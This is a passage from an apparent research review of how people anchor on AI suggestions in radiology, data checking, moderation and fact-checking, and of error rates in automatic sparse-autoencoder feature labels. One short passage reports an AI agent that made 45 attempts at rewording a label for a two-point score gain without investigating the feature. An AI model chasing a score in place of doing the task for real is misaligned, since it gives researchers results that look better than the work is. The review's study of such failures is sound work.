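Other studies also find that people underuse AI advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, found that participants gave too much weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. Its re-analysis of data from Agarwal and colleagues' project found suggestive evidence of further similarities in how radiologists revised their beliefs. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. The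 median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the doctors failed to benefit.

This doesn't contradict the experiments with planted errors. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of the cases where it disagrees with a radiologist. The radiologist can't tell which cases those are, and sides with the AI in half of the disagreements. An experimenter who looks only at the AI's mistakes will find that the radiologist accepts half of them and may call this over-reliance, even though the radiologist would have been right more often by siding with the AI more. A planted-error experiment measures how people respond to wrong advice, so by itself it can't show whether they trust the adviser too much.

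The form of the advice may matter too. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists probabilities, and the radiologists still had to decide what to conclude. A suggested BI-RADS category is already a conclusion, and a suggested feature label is more like that category than like a probability.

### Emissions figures in company reports

Annotators who check routine data have less training than radiologists and less at stake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues studied 2,784 online workers who checked greenhouse gas figures in tables from company reports. Each of ten tables came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" Scope 3 covers emissions from a company's suppliers, products and travel. The researchers had prepared the statements by hand, and experts had already established the correct figures.

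The experiment varied three things at random. The statements for the first three tables were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the rest. Half of the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a statement, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. Half could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured accuracy on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong statements.

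The quality of the first three statements made no clear difference to how people treated the rest. If this also holds for radiologists, the ten right suggestions at the start of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment may have built less trust than its design suggests, though three tables is a short introduction. The bonus had no clear effect either, and paying for accuracy likewise did not reduce anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. But the bonus was small, and most workers could not expect to win it.

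Workers who had to enter a correction when they rejected a statement rejected fewer statements, so they accepted more wrong ones but also wrongly rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but there was no difference in a model that accounted for the workers' characteristics. Approving a feature label usually takes one click, but rejecting it often means writing a better one. This extra work alone could lead reviewers to approve more labels, whatever they think of them.

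The kind of error mattered far more than any of these conditions. Workers caught 82% of errors in which the number contained a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. In the earlier formula, w was about 0.2 for the first two kinds and 0.7 for the third. Planted errors therefore need to resemble the errors the machine makes.

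Anchoring probably doesn't account for all of the 0.7. One of the right statements also required knowledge of the reporting rules, and workers judged it correctly only 21% of the time, so most of them rejected good advice. They evidently didn't understand the rule, and many might have made the same mistakes without a suggestion. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no unaided condition to check this.

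Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. About 44% of the workers had answered a survey on AI and automation a week or more before the task. Those with a less favourable view rejected more of the statements, including more of the correct ones, but were more accurate overall because they caught more errors. This is a correlation, since researchers can't assign attitudes at random, and the short videos that Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues used to try to shift radiologists' attitudes had no significant effect. Still, Beck and colleagues conclude that AI researchers, who probably have a more favourable view of AI than most people, may overlook errors when they evaluate automated systems, a concern that applies directly to interpretability research.

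### Why AI support can still improve screening

The best evidence that AI can help radiologists comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. The trial randomly assigned the women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram in the second group a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings for them.

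Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, or within two years of the last one, were slightly less common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), though the difference could be due to chance. According to Sánchez, AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

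These results are compatible with strong anchoring on wrong suggestions, because the overall effect also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers' detection of cancers that the AI had missed fell by 32 percentage points. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set, so this loss alone would lower overall detection by about 11 points. To offset it, the AI's marks would have to raise detection of the other 26 cancers by about 17 points. If the same AI missed only one cancer in ten, the overall loss would be about 3 points, and a gain of less than 4 points on the other cancers would offset it. By the break-even condition from the earlier section, equally misled readers could find fewer cancers with the AI in the first case and more in the second.

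The same change in where radiologists look can improve or worsen detection. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which the researchers describe as a more efficient search. The search is efficient if the AI has marked the area with the cancer, but if it has marked the wrong place or nothing at all, paying less attention to the rest of the breast makes the cancer easier to miss.

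*What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an opinion piece by the breast radiologist Pesapane, contrasts Taib and colleagues' results with a study from the following week in which AI brought general radiologists closer to specialists in detecting cancer. Pesapane argues that the person reading beside the algorithm explains the difference. The reader's skill and habits surely matter, but both findings could hold for the same reader, since Taib and colleagues' cases were selected because the AI had failed on them, while the later study measured the AI's overall effect.

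The Swedish trial compared two complete ways of organising screening, so it does not show how often its radiologists went along with the AI's mistakes. Some of the improvement may come from using the risk scores to decide which mammograms got a second reader. But the trial does show that any harm from anchoring was too small to cancel the benefits. That can't be assumed for feature labels, where the balance depends on how often the labelling pipeline is wrong and on whether its suggestions improve reviewers' answers when it is right. Many of the cancers that the trial's radiologists missed could also be counted, because they came to light within two years. A wrong feature label that a reviewer has approved may never be discovered unless somebody tests it again.

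## Evidence from content moderation and fact-checking

Content moderators decide whether posts break the law or a platform's rules, often after a machine has assessed them. Their mistakes can be even harder to discover than a missed cancer, because no later test shows whether a post was hateful. Fact-checkers' mistakes are easier to discover, since people can often compare a claim with reliable sources. Experiments in both fields have varied what the machine shows people, from search results to a verdict.

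### How a machine's judgment reaches a moderator

The simplest suggestion a machine can give moderators is a score. Google's Perspective service scores a comment's toxicity, and *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) notes that platforms including Reddit use it. Other systems highlight the words that made a model call a comment toxic, propose the rule that a post breaks, or draft the whole decision. *HateBuffer* (Park et al., 2025) reports that the company TrustLab sells a system that flags potential problems and has people verify its decisions.

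A moderator may know that a machine flagged a post even when the screen shows only the post. Large platforms use automatic scores to guide human review, a process that *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates for hate speech. Someone who works through a queue of high-scoring posts knows that the machine flagged all of them. Hiding the scores would not make that person's judgments independent of the machine's output unless the queue also contained posts picked at random.

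### Judging posts with a machine's help

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowdworkers to write rules for a moderation system instead of judging single posts. Most tried to find the kinds of comments on which the model was reliable, and wrote rules of the form "if a comment contains this word and the model calls it toxic, report it". A control group worked without the model and wrote rules that reported every comment containing a given word. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and half with Reddit comments, on which the model was much less accurate.

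Some participants saw the model's verdict on each comment they looked up. Others also saw the words behind the verdict highlighted, and another group saw all of this plus a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often. In all these groups, a larger share of the reported comments were toxic than when the model worked alone. But people who saw the list chose many more of their rules from it. On Wikipedia this did no harm, because most of the listed words made good rules. On Reddit, only six of the 15 words did better than the model alone, and people with the list wrote less precise sets of rules than people who saw only verdicts or had no model.

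Nobody judged single posts, so the study can't show how accurate people were when the machine was right or wrong. The nearest equivalent is to compare the two sites, where the same kind of hint did harm only when the model was poor. Lai and colleagues suspect that the list drew people to a common swear word that Reddit users also use harmlessly. That word can't explain the whole effect, because 59% of the Reddit participants chose it whether they saw the list or only verdicts.

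In *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), 454 crowdworkers judged 30 posts. One group read explanations by GPT-3.5 and another read explanations by experts, which described the prejudice a post implied or why it was harmless. On one post that stereotyped transgender people, about 40% of unaided participants recognised the problem, compared with 60% of those who read GPT-3.5's correct explanation. On another, GPT-3.5 wrongly described a toxic post as harmless, and accuracy fell from 55% to 40%. The researchers picked these two posts as illustrations, so the rates may not be typical. The experts' explanations, which were all correct, raised accuracy over the 30 posts by 4.7 percentage points.

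The largest experiment with planted AI errors in this area concerns people who report posts to a platform. European Union law requires them to explain why a post is illegal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people in Germany use a mock social media site with 12 posts, two of them illegal, and choose the provision of German criminal law that each illegal post broke. One group had no help. For the second group, the AI highlighted a single provision and gave a short justification. For the third, it gave arguments for and against several provisions without selecting one. In both aided groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

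| Help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One provision, highlighted and justified | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several provisions | 82.0% | 74.0% |

Highlighting one provision improved results by at most a few points when the AI was right, a difference that could be due to chance, and worsened them by 28 points when the AI was wrong. If both differences are real, highlighting one provision gives better results only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. People also worked somewhat faster with one provision highlighted, taking a median of 204 seconds on a correctly assisted post compared with 236.

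Most people rejected the wrong provision even though it came with the strongest case in its favour. They may have done so because they saw alternatives, had to make the selection themselves or read objections, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. As with the emissions figures in *Bias in the Loop*, plausible mistakes misled people most, and they noticed an irrelevant law more easily than one that nearly fitted.

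### Showing evidence or a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, varied more systematically which parts of a machine's output people saw. Crowdworkers judged whether sentences from the chatbot Gemini were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already settled the correct answers by majority vote. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers showed nine groups different selections from this output and gave a tenth group no help. The groups averaged about 72 people.

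The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant was right about only 60.5% of them, and people working alone did better. The table gives the percentage of sentences that people judged correctly under three of the ten conditions. The 45% is an estimate based on the other two figures in its row and the assistant's accuracy.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All |
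|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts had much larger effects, both good and bad. It corrected about half of the answers that would have been wrong, but reversed roughly a quarter of those that would have been right. On these sentences, the harm outweighed the benefit. If the effects stayed the same, the fuller output would do better than the quotations alone if the assistant were right more than about three-quarters of the time.

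People who saw only the machine's overall verdict, without the search results or quotations, did better than unaided people when the verdict was right and not significantly worse when it was wrong. Harm appeared when the verdict came with a confidence level or reasoning. Showing people two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts caused no clear harm, but it didn't help either. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored these outputs because there was so much text.

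The results were different in a later round with more experienced participants. Their unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences was 74.1%, and showing them everything, including the confidence level, reduced it to 70.0%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference. People who are better at a task have less to gain from a machine's right answers and more to lose from its wrong ones, as Fort and Sagot's stronger annotator did with the poor tagger. In the earlier round, paying a bonus for accuracy did not reduce the harm.

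Other fact-checking studies also suggest that an argument for a conclusion can mislead people more than the underlying material does. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowdworkers search results, a language model's explanation or both. People with explanations were faster than people with search results and about as accurate, but they relied too much on the explanations that were wrong. Having both was no better than having search results alone.

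Explanations seem to do less harm when people also read the evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people assessed claims with an AI prediction and two evidence documents, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants followed wrong predictions 39.5% of the time when shown an explanation of the verdict and 35.5% of the time when shown no explanation. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that explanations drawn from the evidence did not increase over-reliance, but warns that selective quotation could be highly persuasive.

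That warning matters for feature labels because activating examples are also selected evidence. A reviewer who sees only the buffer feature's strongest examples may write the same narrow description as the machine without seeing the machine's label.

*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) tested machine-written feature labels as hints in a moderation experiment. It asked 232 crowdworkers whether a chatbot's last reply in a conversation was toxic. Everyone saw an existing human annotation. Each participant judged seven conversations with no further hint, seven with a model's verdict but no explanation, and seven with descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, such as the presence of explicit insults. For the remaining seven, a model trained to point out what the existing annotation had missed provided short explanations with excerpts.

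Accuracy was 49.8% with no further hint, 48.2% with the verdict, 48.0% with the feature descriptions and 60.9% with the explanations and excerpts. The explanations and excerpts differed from the other hints in both form and content, so the excerpts may not be the reason accuracy was higher. The bare verdict may still have influenced people, because gains when it was right could have cancelled losses when it was wrong. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers readily adopted tags from a plain list.

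The low scores are surprising because the existing annotation was right for about 85% of conversations in the dataset. If the sampled conversations were typical, copying the annotation should have produced higher scores than participants achieved with any form of help. Participants may have distrusted the annotation. They may also have understood toxicity differently from the larger group of annotators whose majority vote defined the right answer.

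### What an overturn rate can show

The most direct evidence from working platforms would be the overturn rate, the share of a machine's proposals that human reviewers reject, but such figures are hard to find. According to X's 2024 transparency report, cited by Park et al., automatic systems handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate speech. People therefore still made most of the decisions, but this figure doesn't measure how often they disagreed with a machine.

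Lai and colleagues ran a version of their model on a Reddit community, where it reported comments to the moderators. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments. This shows that people can reject a model when its errors make work for them, though these moderators wouldn't have seen the toxic comments it missed.

On X, a language model drafts some of the notes that add context to posts, then revises them after contributors comment. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) found that this feedback made the notes more helpful, especially when contributors challenged a draft's main claim. But few people took part, and the comments don't record how many readers accepted a faulty draft without objecting.

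Even a published overturn rate would be as hard to interpret as the approval rates discussed earlier. Two invented platforms, whose reviewers keep every correct proposal, show how different systems can produce the same figure:

| | Accurate machine, careful reviewers | Poor machine, compliant reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that are wrong | 5% | 40% |
| Wrong proposals that reviewers reject | 80% | 10% |
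| Overturn rate | 4% | 4% |
| Decisions still wrong after review | 1% | 36% |

Reviewers can also reject correct proposals. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and reviewers overturn 100, but half of the overturned proposals were correct. The overturn rate equals the machine's error rate, yet 100 decisions are still wrong after review. A falling overturn rate is equally ambiguous, since the machine may have improved or reviewers may have stopped checking.

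An independent estimate of the machine's accuracy would help show whether reviewers who rarely reject its labels are approving its mistakes. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found that, on average, 38% of the tweets with the highest hate scores were offensive but not hate speech. If reviewers applied the same definition to a queue of such tweets and rejected only 4% of them, they would be approving many mistakes.

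### Why the evidence is thinner

Research on moderation provides less evidence about anchoring than the work on corpus annotation and radiology does. Most participants in these experiments were crowdworkers or ordinary users, not professional moderators. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) did study real moderators, and describes such published research as scarce. It found that structured explanations made moderators' decisions 7.4% faster, while moderators often ignored generic explanations. The gain in speed doesn't show whether they followed wrong suggestions.

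Correct labels are also less stable in content moderation because policies change. Meta, for example, announced changes to its moderation policies in January 2025. Labels that experts assigned under old rules may be wrong under new ones, and a reviewer who overturns a machine's proposal may be applying a rule that the machine hasn't been updated to follow.

People can disagree even when they apply the same rules. After Meta's automated systems flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times as a possible violation, two human reviewers reached opposite decisions, and specialists had to decide. Li and colleagues measured bias in their experiment, which doesn't require a right answer. They showed 50 people disputes between customers and businesses, half of them with suggestions presented as coming from AI. The suggestions reduced most of the participants' biases towards the more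 powerful side but strengthened a few. The experiment shows that suggestions can change moderators' judgments for better or worse, but it gives no accuracy figures to compare with those from radiology.

Finally, the platforms hold the data. The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, calls access for outside researchers critically important for understanding how these systems perform in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. Researchers need both the machine's proposal and the reviewer's decision for the same posts to calculate even an overturn rate. Checking whether the reviewers were right also requires the posts themselves, including those the platform has removed.

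## How often automatic feature labels are wrong, and whether scores reveal it

Outsiders can check feature labels more easily than moderation decisions, because many networks, their sparse autoencoders and the activating examples are public. The share of labels that are wrong limits how far anchoring can inflate an approval rate. Published estimates of that share range from 4% to 55%, mainly because audits count different things as errors.

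### Fifty labels checked by hand

In a 2026 project, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the labels of the first 50 features in a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2, and 19 failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the labels using Delphi, a library that runs the kind of pipeline Paulo and colleagues designed. To pass, a label had to account for most of the feature's activity, have clear boundaries, take no more than two short sentences, and hold up when tested on edge cases and weak examples. It also had to mention any clear effect the feature had on the text the network produced next.

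| Failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Misses that the feature concerns the output | 7 | A description of input text for a feature that anticipates a next word to do with applications |
| False | 2 | "Short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | An 89-word list of weekdays and time ranges for a feature about times in formal event announcements |

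Only two labels were false in the ordinary sense. Most of the others were partly right, which probably makes them harder to catch. A reviewer who looks at a few examples can see that the tokens all end in "u". To notice that a label is too narrow, the reviewer needs examples that don't fit it, and these may be among the weaker ones that the reviewer never sees. A feature's effect on the output may not be visible in the activating examples.

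The 38% failure rate is imprecise. Even if the first 50 features were as representative as a random sample, the true rate for this autoencoder could plausibly be between 26% and 52%. The rate may differ for other layers, networks and labelling models. It also depends on the five criteria, which Parkhamchuk and Payne chose and applied themselves.

### What activating examples leave out

A standard pipeline shows the labelling model texts that activate a feature, but not what the feature makes the network more likely to write. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and that promotes words connected with war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A reviewer who saw the label "competition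 in business" would find that it fitted the examples well and would have no reason to suspect it was incomplete.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five texts that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activity was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers artificially raised the feature's activity while the network wrote, then did the same with two random features. A judge model picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

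Labels based on activating examples generally did better on the input test, and labels based on the words a feature promotes did better on the output test. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both. The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together. For another 23, the output-based label was a more general version of the other, and the remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. A label can therefore pass both tests and still leave out much of what a feature does.

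In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) distinguish four ways a label and a feature can fail to match. They applied their measures to Neuronpedia's labels for two sparse autoencoders of different sizes, sampling 1,000 features from each. A language model wrote the test texts and rated how strongly texts expressed the labelled concept. All four scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What a high score means | Average, 16,000 features | Average, 65,000 features |
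|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Texts written to fit the label activate the feature more than ordinary texts do | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Responsiveness | In ordinary text, the feature is more active where the labelled concept is present | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Purity | The texts that activate the feature most are nearly all about the concept | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Faithfulness | Changing the feature's activity makes the network write more about the concept | 0.17 | 0.13 |

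Clarity is calculated from pairs of texts, one written to fit the label and one ordinary. The score is |2p − 1|, where p is the share of pairs in which the text written to fit the label activates the feature more. A score of 0.43 thus corresponds to about 72% of pairs, compared with 50% for a useless label.

Disagreement between the measures can show what is wrong with a label. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but its label was just "belt". Clarity was low because new texts written from that label would mostly be about clothing and would not activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity were high because the texts that did activate the feature contained the word. A reviewer who looked only at those texts could easily approve the label.

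Puri and colleagues avoided some of these failures with better prompts and cleaner data, which raised average clarity for the smaller autoencoder from 0.43 to 0.57 and purity from 0.60 to 0.69. Faithfulness stayed at 0.17, probably because the new labels still came from activating examples. But a low faithfulness score doesn't prove that a label is wrong, since the feature may have little effect on the output, or the intervention may have been too crude to reveal its effect.

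Some features with high-scoring labels often fail to activate on texts similar to those that activate them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling a feature's activating examples, without showing it a label, and checked whether the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features with labels that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts. In a blinded check, people judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures.

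A label such as "harmful requests" would be too broad for a feature that doesn't activate on many of the texts it seems to be about, and there may be no short label that fits. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite Tian and colleagues as showing that most interpretable features have this problem, but the study found it in only 82 of 1,347 features, or 6%. The share may be higher among the features that Tian and colleagues excluded, which were rare or depended on longer passages of text. In early trials, Tian and colleagues also found that adding an automatic label to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They suspect the labels were sometimes too general.

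### Why experts' labels scored worse than the machine's

Parkhamchuk and Payne also asked interpretability researchers to label features, and compared their labels with the pipeline's for 27 features. The researchers could test their own texts and change a feature's activity to see what happened. Their labels still scored far lower than the pipeline's on both standard tests, averaging 58.0% against 85.1% on detection and 58.9% against 78.8% on fuzzing.

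Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' labels were better and that the scorer marked them down for being careful. A feature's strongest examples often follow a neat pattern, but they make up less than 2% of its activations, and the rest are much noisier. An expert who tries to cover all of them adds qualifications to the label. The scoring model then has to apply a complicated rule to each text, and makes more mistakes than it would with a simple one.

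One pair of labels supports this view. The pipeline labelled a feature "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. A scorer that applied the expert's label correctly should have done about as well, since that label covered every text the pipeline's did, unless many of the inactive texts contained "thus far" or "to date". But the expert had described the feature as active on "so", "thus" and "to" within these phrases. The scorer may have accepted any text containing "to", which would explain a result not far above chance.

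A third test gives the view some further support. It compares a numerical representation of the label's meaning with representations of the texts, so no model has to apply the label as a rule. The experts' labels scored 85.9%, nearly the same as the pipeline's 87.5%. The experts had therefore usually identified the right subject matter, although the test is coarse and might miss a real difference in quality.

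The experts' labels may also have been worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them better by the same five criteria that the experts wrote them to meet, so that judgment is partly circular. One expert label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. If half of the test texts were active, a scorer that couldn't interpret the label should have got about 50%. The much lower scores suggest that the label led the scorer to the wrong texts, although Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the label was accurate when they tested it by hand. An expert who concentrates on edge cases can also write a label that obscures the main pattern, which would make it hard for a human reader to use too.

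Detection scores can't show whether a label about a feature's output is right, because they don't measure how accurately the label describes the feature's effect on the output. For the feature that predicts words related to applications, the expert's label about output scored 55%, while the pipeline's description of the input scored 85.5%.

A fairer comparison would have people apply both sets of labels. *C²R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, did something similar with ordinary features. Three people did the labelling and scoring models' work on 30 features, and their predictions matched those of GPT-5 mini 97.3% of the time. That figure may be high partly because most texts in such a test are easy or inactive. The correlation between people's scores and the model's was lower, at 0.74. The result suggests that language models apply simple labels much as people do, but it provides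 no evidence about long, qualified ones.

The comparison covers only 27 features, so it can't show whether the experts or the scorer were mainly at fault. But it weakens one reason for deferring to machine-written labels. Paulo and colleagues found that these labels score about as well as a human's, which would mean less if the scoring favours the machine's short, simple style.

### Whether a high score rules out errors

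The evidence is discouraging on whether scores can separate good labels from bad ones, which would let reviewers concentrate on the low scorers. Puri and colleagues took labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 and selected the 10% with the best simulation scores, which measure how well a model can predict a feature's activity from its label. These labels were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity, so selecting by score did not remove labels that described just one of the several things a neuron responds to.

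Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, compared scores with expert judgment more directly. They built a tool for sorting features by whether their labels are right and, if not, whether the fault lies in the label or the feature. Three experts used it on a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. Some features were noisy, meaning that they were active on texts with no common pattern, so no label could be right. A rule based only on scores and other automatic measures classified 10% of these features as noisy and 58% as well explained. The experts recognised 67–87% of the noisy features in their sessions, but they also rejected more features with good labels than the rule did. The reference answers came from one of the researchers, who had help from Claude Opus 4.8, and the rule's results depend on the tool's default cut-offs.

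In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores fall when a network has learned nothing. They replaced the weights of language models with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting networks, and generated and scored labels in the usual way. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. In a control where each word received a new random code every time it occurred, scores were near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in smaller models, as Bricken and colleagues had found with a one-layer network, so the paper's title is broader than its results.

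Labels for a random network can still be correct. Even a scrambled network processes a given word the same way each time, so a sparse autoencoder can find features that are active on a single word. Such features were common in the random networks, and a label such as "the word 'table'" would be correct and score well. But neither a high score nor a reviewer's approval based on the label's fit to the examples shows that the network learned the feature or uses it for anything.

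Scores for individual features also change a great deal for reasons unrelated to the feature. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the scoring while changing the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the labelling model or the wording of the label. They measured reliability as

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value near 1 means each feature keeps roughly the same score when the set-up changes, while near 0 a feature's score varies so much that it hardly distinguishes that feature from others. The table gives the reliability of detection, the steadiest of their four scores, in the two models they tested.

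| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Labelling model | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Rewording a label made little difference, but drawing new examples from the same collection changed the scores almost completely. For detection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random lists would. Low reliability across collections may arise because a feature really behaves differently in computer code and in encyclopaedia articles, but that can't explain low reliability across draws from the same collection.

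This instability did not show up in the average scores. The smaller model's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts, so a researcher can get a steady average for a set of labels while having almost no idea which are bad. Comparisons between sparse autoencoders are also risky, because the choice of autoencoder never accounted for more than 11% of the variation in any score. These results come from a few hundred features at most and a single scoring model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other pipelines.

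The forum trial in which one feature got both a Redbubble label and an e-commerce label had even less encouraging results. For 40 features, detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance with all three labelling methods. On the test that compares meanings, about 40% of the labels were closer to texts that did not activate the feature than to texts that did. Each label came from information about a feature's five strongest examples, and the test used the next ten. The trial's author concluded that either the labels or the tests were broken, and later called this split of the examples inadequate.

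Parkhamchuk and Payne's pipeline scored 85% on the same kind of test. Broadly similar tools produced such different results that a score means little unless the reader knows how the researchers chose the examples. A pipeline can also optimize for a high score. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an AI agent that could run experiments before labelling a feature, but it once made 45 attempts at rewording a label for a gain of two percentage points, without investigating any further. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label did better than both the agent and the standard pipeline.

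### Groups of features judged through their labels

Labels can also distort comparisons between people and machines when the labels themselves are the evidence. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) studied diagrams of the features that contribute to a network's answer. Researchers make these diagrams readable by grouping related features. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", they might group several features under "Texas". Annotating one diagram can take an hour or two, so Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups.

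They compared the pipeline's groups with human ones for 15 diagrams. A model summarised each group from the descriptions of its features. In one test, a judge model read this summary and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one feature that belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten texts activated features in the group. The table shows the version of the pipeline whose groups were closest in size to the human ones.

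| Groups | Picking the right feature description | Picking the right texts |
|---|---|---|
| Made by GPT-5 mini | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The machine's 14-point lead in the first test disappears in the second. A likely reason is that GPT-5 mini grouped features by reading their descriptions, and the first test scored the groups against the same descriptions. People had other evidence, such as the prompt and the feature's place in the diagram. Suppose a feature is active on the word "in" and makes the network more likely to name a capital city, but its description mentions only prepositions. A person who knows about the capitals may correctly group it with other features that promote them. The first test would count this as a mistake, because a description about prepositions doesn't match a group about capitals.

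Patel and colleagues repeated the tests with judges from Google and Anthropic. The machine's full set of groups kept a large lead in the first test, and the researchers concluded that judge bias was not an important problem. But changing the judge doesn't change the descriptions, so this check can't rule out the advantage described here. The second test is a better check because it uses real texts, though the group summaries still come from machine-written descriptions. It may also be less sensitive to differences between groups, which would be another reason for the tie.

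The parsers in Berzak and colleagues' experiment had a similar advantage when the reference answers came from their own output. Machine-written feature labels could gain the same advantage whenever researchers count a reviewer's answer as wrong because it differs from the label.

### What error rate to expect

Error rates differ widely across the audits, but many of the differences disappear when the audits are grouped by what they count as an error. The figures from Kim and colleagues are the range across their three experts.

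| What counts as an error | Share of labels | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| The label is false | 4% | Parkhamchuk and Payne |
| The examples share a pattern that the labels miss | 5–9% | Kim and colleagues |
| The label is false, too broad or too narrow | 18% | Parkhamchuk and Payne |
| As above, or it misses an effect on the output | 32% | Parkhamchuk and Payne |
| As above, or it is unclear or too long | 38% | Parkhamchuk and Payne |
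| No label is adequate, often because the feature has no clear pattern | 49–55% | Kim and colleagues |

Kim and colleagues' figures cover far more features but are less reliable than they look. Each expert reached a final verdict on only 85 to 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended those verdicts to the other 16,000 or so. The extended verdicts scored only 0.23 to 0.29 against the researcher's reference answers, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' own verdicts. All three experts nevertheless classed far more features as noisy (43–46% of the total) than as good features with bad labels.

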